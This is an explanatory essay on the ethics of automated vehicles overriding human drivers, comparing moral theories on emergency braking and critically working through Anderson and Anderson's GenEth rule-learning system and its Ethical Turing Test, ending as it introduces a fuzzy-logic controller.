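# When an automated vehicle should take control: driver autonomy, harm and collision

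## The choice between taking control and leaving it with the driver

Many cars can now brake or steer without a command from the driver, and some aircraft can pull out of a dive without one from the pilot. The engineers who build such systems have to decide in advance when the machine should act against the human. This decision involves ethics as well as control engineering, because any rule for braking also ranks the driver's freedom against the safety of the people nearby. An intervention occurs when the vehicle brakes, steers, limits speed or refuses to move, either without the human's command or against it. If the system could intervene but does not, it leaves control with the human, and the vehicle continues on its present course. In a driver override, the human cancels or overpowers an intervention.

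A driver is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, 26 metres behind a stopped car, and has not braked. Her car covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking (8 metres per second squared, ignoring the short delay before the brakes take effect). The system therefore has about one second to start braking hard before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

The sensors cannot show what the driver is about to do. She may be reading a message, already moving her foot to the pedal, or planning to slip into a free turning lane at the last moment, a manoeuvre known as a "flying pass". Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a flying pass looks identical to the moments before a rear-end crash.

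### Collision, harm and the cost of intervening

With the stopped car, preventing a collision and preventing harm require the same action. They coincide partly by chance, because a collision is physical contact with an object, vehicle or person, whether or not anyone is hurt, while harm is injury or death, inside or outside the vehicle.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a paper about software that learns from ethicists' verdicts when to take control, includes a case where preventing harm differs from preventing collision. A driver, alone in her car, finds a bale of hay in her lane. She cannot change lanes, and the vehicle close behind will run into her if she brakes suddenly. She starts to brake. Anderson and Anderson judge that the system should take control, although they score both options as failing to prevent a collision. The options differ mostly in the danger to people, and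 a system built only to avoid contact would miss that difference.

Harm can also begin with no obstacle in the road. If a driver loses consciousness on an empty, straight road, she needs help at once, even though the car is still in its lane. A system that takes control only when it detects an obstacle will act too late.

The driver's autonomy matters even when the intervention works. Anderson and Anderson describe six driving cases and mark every takeover as a violation of respect for the driver's autonomy. They include the case most like that of the stopped car, in which a person stands in the road, the driver has not begun to brake, and they think the takeover is plainly right. This seems correct. A takeover can be justified and still violate the driver's autonomy, and a designer who gives that violation no weight has no reason to prefer a warning when a warning would be enough.

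### Control over the car and control over one's life

A vehicle can affect two kinds of autonomy separately. In 2020, fourteen experts wrote a report for the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles. They asked designers to protect both people's capacity to decide about their movements and their capacity to set their own ends in life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) distinguish these two kinds in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*. Control autonomy is a person's direct command of what the vehicle does from moment to moment. Autonomy over ends is the ability to pursue one's own goals and values, including where to go and which risks to accept.

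Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish control autonomy from autonomy over ends using three levels of control from the traffic psychologist John Michon. Control autonomy covers the operational level, where a driver pushes pedals and turns the wheel, and the tactical level, where she overtakes, turns, stops or speeds. Autonomy over ends covers the strategic level, where she picks the destination and route and weighs the costs and risks of the trip. The two categories overlap, however. Santoni de Sio and Fossa list route choice under both, and a tactical choice such as speed can serve a driver's most important end. In one of Anderson and Anderson's cases, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and they would leave control with him.

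Control autonomy and autonomy over ends conflict most openly over full automation. A fully automated car would take someone whose eyesight rules out a driving licence to work, to the doctor and to her friends, but it would give her no say over the steering or the brakes. She could not drive a car designed to keep a human in command, so she would have to stay at home. Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that control autonomy favours partial automation, while autonomy over ends largely favours full automation. They add that some people count driving itself among the things that make life good, which complicates this division. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, thinks that designers must accept this ambiguity for now.

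The case of the stopped car shows the same split on a smaller scale. Braking takes the pedals from the driver for a second or two, but it serves almost any purpose she could have, since few plans survive a serious crash. Fossa (2024) argues similarly in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* that automated emergency braking can help drivers cope with physical and psychological limits on their own autonomy. Drivers don't choose to react slowly. But the argument holds only if the system has guessed the driver's purpose correctly. If she was moving to the turning lane, braking takes away her control and also stops her from carrying out her plan.

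### Who is driving

Whether an intervention acts against a driver depends on who is driving. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from the engineering standards body SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2 the system gives sustained help with steering, speed or both, while the human does the rest of the driving and watches the road. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to take over on request, and at Level 5 the system can drive wherever a human could.

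SAE assigns no automation level to emergency braking, electronic stability control or some kinds of lane-keeping assistance, because these systems act only for a moment in a hazardous situation and do not take over the driver's role. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, since SAE defines roles by what the design expects of people rather than what they actually do. The woman behind the stopped car is therefore driving before, during and after any intervention, even if she is looking at her phone.

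In shared control, the driver and the automated system act on the vehicle at the same time and the system combines their commands, as when a motor adds force to a steering wheel that the driver is also turning. In traded control, they take turns controlling the vehicle.

### Comparing expected harm

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, or by its expected results when the outcome is uncertain. In the case of the stopped car, they would list what might be true in that second and what each choice would lead to under each possibility.

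| What is true | Probability | If the car brakes | If the car leaves control |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no danger to avert | *f* | False activation: harm *S* | No harm |
| The hazard is real and the driver will deal with it in time | *n* | Nuisance activation: harm *S* | No harm |
| The hazard is real and the driver will not deal with it in time | *m* | Harm falls to *R* | Missed activation: harm *H* |

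The three probabilities add up to one. *S* is the expected harm from braking that nobody needed, for instance because a following car runs into the back. *R* is the harm that remains when the car brakes with good reason, and *H* is the harm if it should have braked and did not. Leaving control then has an expected harm of *m* × *H*, and braking has one of *m* × *R* + (*f* + *n*) × *S*. The car should brake if

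*m* × (*H* − *R*) > (*f* + *n*) × *S*.

In an invented example, *f* is 0.1, *n* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.2, so the driver will probably cope by herself. *H* is 0.30 serious injuries, *R* is 0.02 and *S* is 0.01. Leaving her in control gives 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 expected serious injuries, while braking gives 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.012. Braking remains less harmful until the chance that she fails to react falls to about one in 29. With these harm values, a consequentialist would accept a system that brakes unnecessarily 28 times for every time braking is needed.

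If a lorry is close behind her, *S* might rise to 0.10 and *R* to 0.11, with the other figures unchanged. Braking now would then result in 0.102 expected injuries, compared with 0.060 for leaving control with her, and the system should leave it with her unless the chance that she fails to react exceeds about a third. Waiting also changes the figures. Each tenth of a second gives the system more evidence about whether she will brake, but *R* rises towards *H* because there is less road left to stop in.

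The best consequentialist case for intervening rests on the first set of numbers, where a crash is so much worse than a needless jolt that even a modest chance of preventing a crash justifies many jolts. The best case for leaving control with the driver considers the longer-term effects of intervening. Goodall argues that a car that tried to guarantee safety would have to evade many harmless manoeuvres like the flying pass every day, which he calls impractical and dangerous. After a month of this, drivers may also switch the system off, and it would then prevent no crashes.

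The inequality leaves out autonomy and fairness. A designer can account for autonomy by adding a term *A* to the right-hand side for what the driver loses when the car overrides her. In the first example, braking is still the better choice as long as *A* is below 0.048 serious injuries, but the inequality gives no way to decide whether it is. On fairness, Goodall criticises utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, for adding up benefits without considering who receives them. A car that minimises the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the injury to the rider without a helmet would probably cost more. Similarly, the inequality does not distinguish an injury to the inattentive driver from an injury to the lorry driver who did nothing wrong.

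### Duties, and doing against allowing

Deontologists hold that people have duties and rights that a better overall outcome cannot simply override. Their strongest argument for intervening in the case of the stopped car is that the people in it have a claim not to be struck from behind. The driver has no right to strike them, so a system that stops her takes away nothing she was entitled to. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* makes a related argument based on a duty of care to other road users rather than a calculation about whose life is worth more.

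The strongest deontological argument for leaving control with the driver rests on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If the car brakes and the lorry runs into it, the system has caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened. If the system does nothing and the driver hits the stopped vehicle, the driver has caused the collision and the system has only failed to prevent it. Many people think causing an injury is worse than letting one happen. On that view, a system should intervene only when doing so is very unlikely to hurt someone who was not already in danger.

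The distinction between causing harm and allowing it probably matters less here than it does between strangers. A passer-by who fails to rescue a swimmer is in a different position from a lifeguard who stays in the chair. An emergency braking system is much closer to the lifeguard, because its makers sold it to brake when a collision is imminent.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on how ordinary people judge this choice. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian, including one in which a human drove and a machine could override the human. In one story, the human held a safe course and the machine swerved into the pedestrian. In another, the human held a fatal course and the machine did nothing. Among 382 participants who judged cars with both a human and a machine driver, the machine was rated about 78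 for blame and causal responsibility when it wrongly swerved (calculated by adding the regression coefficients) and about 49 when it failed to act.

Another result from the same study is evidence against reading this as leniency towards omissions. A fully autonomous car that failed to swerve, with no human driver to share the fault, scored about 76, so inaction reduced the machine's blame very little unless there was also a human to blame. The lower blame for machines also has limits. Awad and colleagues found no difference between the blame for humans and for machines in a further study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

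Blame is a poor guide to what is right, but manufacturers fear it, so these ratings would give a cautious company a reason to leave control with the driver more often than safety alone would justify.

Fixed rules also have a more practical weakness because, as Goodall observes, computers apply them literally. His example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human. A car following that law might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

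### Duties that can give way, and the conduct of a good driver

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one outweighs it. Preventing harm, preventing collisions and respecting the driver's autonomy can all be such duties, with none of them supreme. For the stopped car, the case for intervening is that preventing serious injury outweighs avoiding a brief loss of control for the driver. The case for leaving the driver in control gets stronger as the stakes fall. If the obstacle is an empty cardboard box, a duty to avoid contact hardly outweighs the driver's authority over her own car.

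Ross's theory is also useful to designers because it holds that an outweighed duty still counts. The system therefore still has obligations to the driver when it overrides her. It should warn her first if there is time, brake no harder than necessary and return control promptly. But the theory does not assign weights to the duties. Ross left the weighing to judgement, which software cannot exercise without help. Goodall describes an early program, named W.D. after Ross, that tried to learn the weights from test cases that experts had judged. Anderson and Anderson's work continues that approach.

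Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do in the system's place, and a driving instructor with a second brake pedal is a useful comparison. A good instructor would brake behind the stopped car if the pupil seemed not to have noticed it, but would not intervene in many merely clumsy approaches, because people learn to drive by driving. This need for practice is the best virtue-based argument for leaving control with the driver. Santoni de Sio and Fossa describe driving as a moral experience, in which care or recklessness shows in how a person handles the car. A driver whom the system always rescues gets less practice at care. A test-track study cited by Goodall gives this worry a little support. A quarter of the drivers in cars with automated lane keeping were reading while the automation was on, even with a researcher present. But those cars were steering continuously,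 and the finding may not apply to an emergency brake that acts once a year, which gives a driver much less to rely on.

### Mill's bridge, and interference for the driver's own good

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), is the classic limit on interference. It holds that people answer to society only for conduct that affects the interests of others. Society may advise or persuade people about conduct that concerns only themselves, but may not compel them. The principle clearly allows interference with the driver behind the stopped car, since there are people in front of her. Mill added that harm to others does not always justify interfering, so the principle permits the braking but does not require it.

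The choice is harder if the stopped car is empty and the driver is alone on the road, because then only she is at risk. Mill describes a similar case, in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water. But when harm is possible rather than certain, Mill holds that a bystander may only warn the person, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

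With one second to act, the system falls between Mill's two rules. It has no time to warn the driver, which favours taking the wheel, but harm is not certain, which favours a warning. Mill's exception for people too absorbed to reflect resolves some cases, since a driver deep in a text message is a fair modern example. A driver lining up a flying pass is absorbed only in driving, so Mill would leave her in control.

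Paternalism is interfering with a person for their own good. Whether emergency braking on an empty road counts as paternalism depends on the definition. The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* requires the interference to be against the person's will, and most drivers who have not seen an obstacle would welcome the braking. The philosophical paper *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference without the person's consent or with indifference to her values and preferences, and covers omissions as well as acts. Automatic braking that doesn't take into account what the driver wants would probably count under this definition.

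The more useful division is between soft paternalism, which interferes when a person's choice is not competent or informed, and hard paternalism, which interferes when it is. Braking for a driver who has not noticed the car ahead is soft, because she has not chosen to hit it. Braking for a farmer who sees loose straw across the lane and decides to drive through it is hard. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes soft paternalism as the doctrine that such interference may be justified only when the choice is not substantially voluntary. He reports a simple argument for going further, that if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He sets two objections against it. The practical one is that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy even when it turns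 out well.

No sensor can reliably tell whether a driver has chosen a risk or failed to notice it. The best available evidence is what the driver does next. Someone who presses the accelerator firmly after the brakes come on has most likely seen the obstacle and made a decision, which is a good reason to let a driver override succeed when nobody else is at risk. Speeding is harder to fit into this scheme. A driver who exceeds the limit usually knows it and has had plenty of time to think, so braking for her own good would be hard paternalism, but the harm principle also applies because she might hit other people.

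## GenEth, a rule for taking control learned from ethicists' verdicts

Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built GenEth to turn that judgement into a rule. An ethicist describes cases to the program and says which of two actions is right in each, and GenEth searches for a general rule that is consistent with every verdict so far. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain that they start from cases because Ross's defenders held that it is obvious in particular situations which duty should take priority. If that is right, enough such cases might reveal the rule behind them.

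GenEth's driving example concerns a driver who is speeding, leaving her lane or about to hit something. The automated vehicle can only take control or leave it with her.

### Turning a case into numbers

The Andersons begin with ethically relevant features, meaning aspects of an action that matter morally. Each feature gives rise to a duty to minimise it, as with harm, or to maximise it, as with respect for autonomy. A positive integer records how far an action satisfies a duty, a negative integer records how far it violates the duty, and zero means the duty is not involved.

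For driving, GenEth uses five duties: preventing collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. It represents each action as a list of five integers, one for each duty, in that order.

Suppose a driver keeps weaving out of her lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), because it keeps the car in its lane but violates her autonomy. Leaving control with her scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The Andersons judge that the system should take control, so GenEth subtracts the second set of scores from the first and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Each number in the result is a duty differential, which measures how much better or worse the right action does on that duty. GenEth also reverses the signs to make a negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), which must not satisfy the finished rule.

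| Case | Taking control | Leaving control | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves out of her lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
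| 4. A hay bale is ahead, a vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the limit with no apparent excuse | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. A person is in front and the driver has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

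Assigning these scores takes a good deal of ethical judgement before any learning starts. In Case 6, both actions get 0 for preventing collision, although the car is about to hit someone. The Andersons explain collisions in passing as damage to vehicles, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning, so hitting a pedestrian counts only as harm.

They also give every takeover −1 for autonomy and every decision to leave the driver in control +1. A brief correction back into the lane therefore gets the same score as slowing a driver on her way to hospital, even though the correction takes away only some control autonomy and slowing her also interferes with the purpose of her journey.

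In the hospital case, the Andersons treat a hospital destination in the car's navigation system as evidence of an emergency, but a nurse who is late for work would enter the same destination. Their harm score seems to count only the passenger's need for treatment and not the danger to people the speeding car might hit.

### Learning from the first two cases

GenEth expresses its rule, which the Andersons call a principle, as a test on a pair of actions *a* and *b*:

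*p*(*a*, *b*) is true if (Δ₁ ≥ *v*₁ and Δ₂ ≥ *v*₂ and … and Δ₅ ≥ *v*₅), or if the differentials meet any of the rule's other sets of bounds.

Here Δ₁ to Δ₅ are the five differentials of *a* over *b*, and each *v* is a lower bound. Each set of bounds is a clause, and *a* counts as ethically preferable to *b* if the differentials satisfy at least one clause. GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with a rule that accepts every case and raises the bounds until the rule rejects all the negative ones. If the rule then also rejects a positive case, GenEth adds a clause that accepts it.

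When the ethicist enters Case 1, it involves only collision, lane and autonomy. Its differentials are (0, 0, 2), and those of its negative case are (0, 0, −2). Scores so far run from −1 to 1, so differentials can run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with the clause (−2, −2, −2), whose lower bounds accept both cases. Raising the bound on collision or lane cannot separate them, because both cases have zeros there. Raising the autonomy bound by one step, to −1, excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. The rule now requires an autonomy differential of at least −1. Given how the Andersons score autonomy, a system with this rule would always leave control with the driver.

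GenEth raises bounds only as far as the negative cases require, so it stops at −1 instead of going up to 2. The rule can therefore cover situations that nobody has entered yet, but its verdicts on them are guesses.

Case 2 adds (0, 2, −2) and its negative, (0, −2, 2), and GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). A lane bound of −1 excludes the new negative case, and an autonomy bound of −1 excludes the old one. But the clause now rejects Case 2 itself, where the autonomy differential is −2. GenEth therefore opens a second clause at the lowest bounds and raises its lane bound to 1. The negative cases have lane differentials of 0 and −2, so they fail, while Case 2 passes with 2. After two cases the rule is:

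(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1.

Case 3 adds the duties on speed and harm, but the existing rule already gives the right verdict, so GenEth doesn't change it. Case 4 widens the scales for collision and harm to a range of −2 to 2 and requires a third clause. The rule then accepts an action if lane is at least 1, or if collision is at least 1, or if lane and autonomy are both at least −1 and harm is at least −3.

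This four-case rule fails when applied to Case 6, a check the Andersons do not report. Leaving control with the driver has a lane differential of 0, an autonomy differential of 2 and a harm differential of −2, so it satisfies the last of those clauses, while taking control satisfies none. The rule would therefore let the driver run into the pedestrian, even though the four verdicts behind it are sensible. Adding Case 6 to the training cases corrects this, but someone has to think of adding it.

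GenEth can help the ethicist notice when a duty is missing or a scale is too narrow. Anderson and Anderson give an example in an earlier paper about a machine that reminds patients to take medicine and can notify an overseer when a patient refuses a dose. In the first case, missing the dose would harm the patient, and notifying is right. In the second, the dose would bring only a small benefit, and the ethicist says not to notify. The preferred action then does no better than the other on any duty entered so far, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy. A third case has the same scores as the second, but the benefit is considerable and the verdict is to notify. The ethicist resolves this contradiction by widening the scale for benefit.

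These prompts work well for contradictions between cases, and GenEth can also prompt the ethicist for cases about duties that the rule does not yet use. It cannot flag a wrong score, such as one that gives too much weight to a hospital destination as evidence of an emergency.

### The five clauses

From all six driving cases GenEth derived five clauses. The table names each after its main duty.

| Clause | Condition on the differentials | Cases that satisfy it |
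|---|---|---|
| Lane | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Collision | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| Harm | harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| Speed | speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all ≥ −1 | 1 |

(Readers who compare this with Anderson and Anderson will find that they number the speed and autonomy clauses in the opposite order from the one in which they print them. They also match Case 4 with the collision clause alone, although it satisfies the harm clause as well.)

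Taking control always has an autonomy differential of −2, so it can never satisfy the autonomy clause and must be justified by its effect on lane-keeping, collision, harm or speed. Leaving the driver in control can satisfy the autonomy clause, but only if it is no more than one point worse on lane-keeping, speed or harm, so respect for autonomy does little more than break ties.

Even the driver bound for the hospital keeps control because of her passenger's safety. Her case, Case 3, satisfies the harm clause, which does not mention autonomy, but fails the autonomy clause because she is speeding. The verdict also depends on the harm score. If the ethicist counted the danger to other road users and the harm differential fell from 2 to 0, only taking control would satisfy a clause, and the system would slow her down. At a differential of 1, both actions would satisfy a clause.

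### Conflicts the clauses do not settle

The Andersons correctly describe the rule as complete and consistent with its training cases, since it accepts all six and rejects all six reversals. A car will also meet other cases, so the calculations below, which are not in the Andersons' papers, apply the published clauses to new differentials.

When harm and autonomy conflict with differentials of 2 and −2, as in Case 6, the rule clearly favors taking control. Taking control satisfies the harm clause, while leaving control with the driver fails the autonomy clause because it is two points worse on harm. If the harm differential is only 1, both actions satisfy their clauses, so the rule ranks each action above the other.

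The rule does worse when preventing a collision conflicts with respecting the driver's autonomy. If a driver is about to roll into an empty parked car at walking pace, with nobody at risk, taking control might score (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Taking control then has a collision differential of 2, which satisfies the collision clause. Leaving the driver in control has differentials of (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0), which satisfy the autonomy clause because that clause sets no bound on collision. The rule therefore prefers each action to the other, and it would still do so if the damage were severe enough to raise the collision differential to its maximum of 4.

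This is because the six verdicts contain no information about this conflict. The two actions differ on collision only in Case 4, where the harm clause gives the right answer anyway. Without the collision clause, the remaining four clauses still fit every case. A seventh case would settle the matter. If ethicists thought the system should brake for the parked car, GenEth would have to add a collision bound of −1 to the autonomy clause. If they thought it should leave the driver alone, GenEth would have to narrow the collision clause or drop it.

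An even more troubling conflict is between lane-keeping and harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the system could steer her back. Steering back gains two points on lane and could lose as many as four on harm. The lane clause contains no other condition, so steering back satisfies it, while letting her swerve satisfies the harm clause. The rule therefore treats steering towards the child as equal to letting the driver avoid it. Case 1 does not prevent this. The driver there also changes lane to get round something, but the Andersons gave both actions −1 for lane, so GenEth could not learn from that case how to handle the conflict.

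These ties matter because Anderson and Anderson propose in 2015 that a system should sort its possible actions by the rule and may choose any of those tied for best. That is sensible for a robot with two equally useful errands, but much less so when the tie exists because nobody entered the relevant case. In the medication paper they acknowledge a simpler version of this problem. A rule with one duty and a bound of −1 also accepts pairs of equally good actions, so they call its verdicts on untested cases provisional and tighten the bound when the problem shows up. The 2015 paper reprints the six driving cases and the five clauses unchanged.

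The rule has another problem when the system has a third option. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), a follow-up on agents governed by a GenEth principle, describes the principle as a comparison function for a sorting routine, which works only if the comparisons are consistent with one another. Suppose that leaving control with the driver scores 1 for autonomy and −1 for harm, a warning scores 0 on both, and braking scores −1 for autonomy and 1 for harm. The rule ranks a warning equal to both leaving control and braking, yet it ranks braking above leaving control. The Andersons say that their relation is transitive and divides actions into groups of equal rank. Neither is true with these scores, so the order in which a program compares the actions could affect which one it chooses.

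A weighted sum would avoid the contradictions because it cannot rank each of two actions above the other. The Andersons rejected weights because they had proved in earlier work that linear weights cannot capture the relations between duties, but weights of 2 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 3 for harm give the right verdict in all six driving cases. This weighted sum would also let the driver avoid the child.

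But other weights fit the six cases equally well. With a collision weight of 2, the system brakes for the parked car, and with a weight of 0.5, it leaves the driver in control. A designer who chose either number would be making an ethical judgement that the ethicists never made. With GenEth, anyone who checks can at least see from the contradictory ranking that this judgement is missing. That is probably the best argument for its clauses, but it depends on someone checking before the system reaches a road.

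### Five ethicists and 28 questions

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check their rules. The program does well if its answers to questions about ethical dilemmas usually match an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

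This support is weaker than it first appears, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, which leaves 95 matches out of 112, or about 85%. That is still high, and it suggests that the project's verdicts were not unusual.

About 60% of the test questions came from cases that GenEth had used in training. GenEth adjusts the bounds until its rule fits these cases, so its answers always match the verdicts for those cases. These questions therefore test whether other ethicists agree with the training verdicts, but not whether the rule handles new situations.

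Six of the eight driving questions were the training cases. One of the other two was about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. This is a good question because GenEth learned its speed clause from a driver far over the limit but set the bound at only 1. If we score mild speeding as the Andersons do in the hospital case, with a differential of 2, the rule has the vehicle take control from the mildly speeding driver too. The last question described the hay bale without the vehicle behind. Neither of these two new questions involves a conflict between lane-keeping and someone's safety, or between damage to property alone and the driver's wish to keep control.

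The Andersons think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. This would probably raise agreement, but the study also needs to test whether five integers capture a real situation, and it can't do that if the questions already direct the ethicist to the five duties.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to judging a system by whether its answers match. They propose verification as a better standard, with systems designed to be transparent and to represent explicitly how norms lead to decisions. GenEth does rather well by this standard. Its rule is short enough to check by hand, and checking it reveals conflicts that the 28 questions did not.

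### Relying on agreement

The Andersons' method depends on agreement among ethicists. They argue that ethicists agree about many particular cases, even if they disagree about theory. They also expect more agreement on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. They say machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth can also show whether two ethicists disagree because they see different features in a case, assign different degrees to the same feature, or weigh the features differently.

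The test results give the second claim some support. Questions about a patient refusing treatment were the most contested, and the Andersons observe that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. But four outside ethicists are a small sample, and most of the driving questions were easy, such as whether to leave control with a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian.

Their advice not to let machines decide disputed cases is harder to follow in a car than in a clinic. A medical program can refer the question to a doctor, but if a car does not take control, the driver keeps it, which is one of the two options in dispute. For a car already on the road, the advice therefore means favouring the driver's command whenever ethicists disagree. That policy may be defensible, but it ranks autonomy first in exactly the cases where ethicists have not agreed to do so. The alternative is to keep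 the system off the market until they agree, but it would prevent no harm in the meantime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a widely used method in moral philosophy in which people adjust principles and judgements to each other, in the light of argument and theory, until the two are consistent. GenEth follows part of this method. When two cases contradict each other, the ethicist may change a verdict or add a feature. When no cases contradict each other, the program treats the verdicts as fixed and builds a new rule around them. It has no step at which an ethicist notices that the lane clause permits steering towards a child and revises the rule for that reason. An ethicist could do this informally by inventing the missing case, and anyone who used GenEth for a real car would need to do so many times.

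*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey, contrasts GenEth, which relies on experts, with the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that asks the public about dilemmas. One advantage of using ethicists is that they can be asked which feature of a case led to their judgement, which GenEth needs to know. But a panel of ethicists has no special authority over how much a driver should value her own control.

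### Probability and time

The Andersons deliberately leave how likely an outcome is and when it will happen out of the five integers. They call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the values of features without being ethical features themselves. In their view, another component of the system should work out the current values, and the rule should then compare them. They allow that each clause might one day have a probability reflecting how many ethicists agreed with the verdicts behind it.

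This division of labour is reasonable in principle, since a fact about a driver's reaction time is not an ethical judgement. But problems arise when the other component supplies expected values. In Case 6, let *q* be the probability that the driver will fail to brake in time. The two actions are equal on harm if she would brake in time and differ by 2 if she would not, so the expected harm differential is 2*q*. Taking control satisfies the harm clause only if 2*q* is at least 1, meaning *q* is at least one half. Leaving control satisfies the autonomy clause whenever *q* is one half or less.

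On this reading, the car would brake for the pedestrian only if the driver's chance of failing was more than one half. With the most severe harm scores, which differ by 4, the threshold falls to one in four. With the invented figures for the stopped car, it was about one in 29. No ethicist chose the threshold of one half. It follows from the bound of 1, which GenEth uses because 1 is the next integer after 0.

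Timing raises a similar problem, because the scores don't record it. In Case 6 the moment is "fast approaching" when the driver can no longer avoid the person. The verdict depends on that detail, since a warning might be enough a few seconds earlier. In the medication paper, Anderson and Anderson recognise that a system should ideally consider actions it could take later, because one option may remain available while another may not. This difference is central to emergency braking, because a system that waits briefly can usually still brake.

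They did account for time in a prototype eldercare robot. An overseer told the robot when a patient should take a medicine, how much harm could follow if she did not, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, with similar figures for the benefit. The robot then raised or lowered the scores for each duty as the hours passed. This works because a doctor can supply the figures in advance and the harm develops slowly. A car would have only a fraction of a second to estimate whether the driver has noticed the hazard, and GenEth relies on something else to have made that estimate already.

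### Later uses of the method

The eldercare robot became the main example in the Andersons' later work. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how they connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao, a small humanoid robot that had to choose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient about medicine and notifying an overseer. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) extended this to a physical robot. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists work from 2020 on using public opinion in policy decisions, which suggests they are also interested in the judgements of people who aren't ethicists.

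GenEth's ability to explain its decisions would transfer to vehicles better than its other features. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that GenEth can state how two options compared on each ethical feature and point to the principle that decided between them. The Andersons add that each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases that produced it. After a crash, an investigator could learn that the car had steered because of the lane clause, that this clause came from a single case about a weaving driver, and that nobody had considered a child in the road. The Andersons preferred inductive logic programming to other learning methods partly for this reason and partly because it can work with few examples, which helps because agreed verdicts are scarce in this field.

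Other researchers have used the same kind of learning for different purposes. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) starts from a company's code of ethics for customer service, whose principles, such as honesty and confidentiality, are too abstract to apply directly. The system learns more detailed rules from interactions with customers over time. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues use this kind of learning to help people understand the decisions of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. This second use may be more realistic for a car. Engineers could train or program a controller by other means, then extract a readable rule from its behaviour, which ethicists could check for mistakes like the one about the child.

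## A fuzzy-logic controller that scores whether to take over

GenEth uses whole-number scores that an ethicist assigns to each case, but a moving car produces continuous readings. Ajit Narayanan, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, wanted a method that could use these readings directly. His 2019 paper, *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, describes a controller that turns distance, lane position and speed into a score for whether the vehicle should take over.

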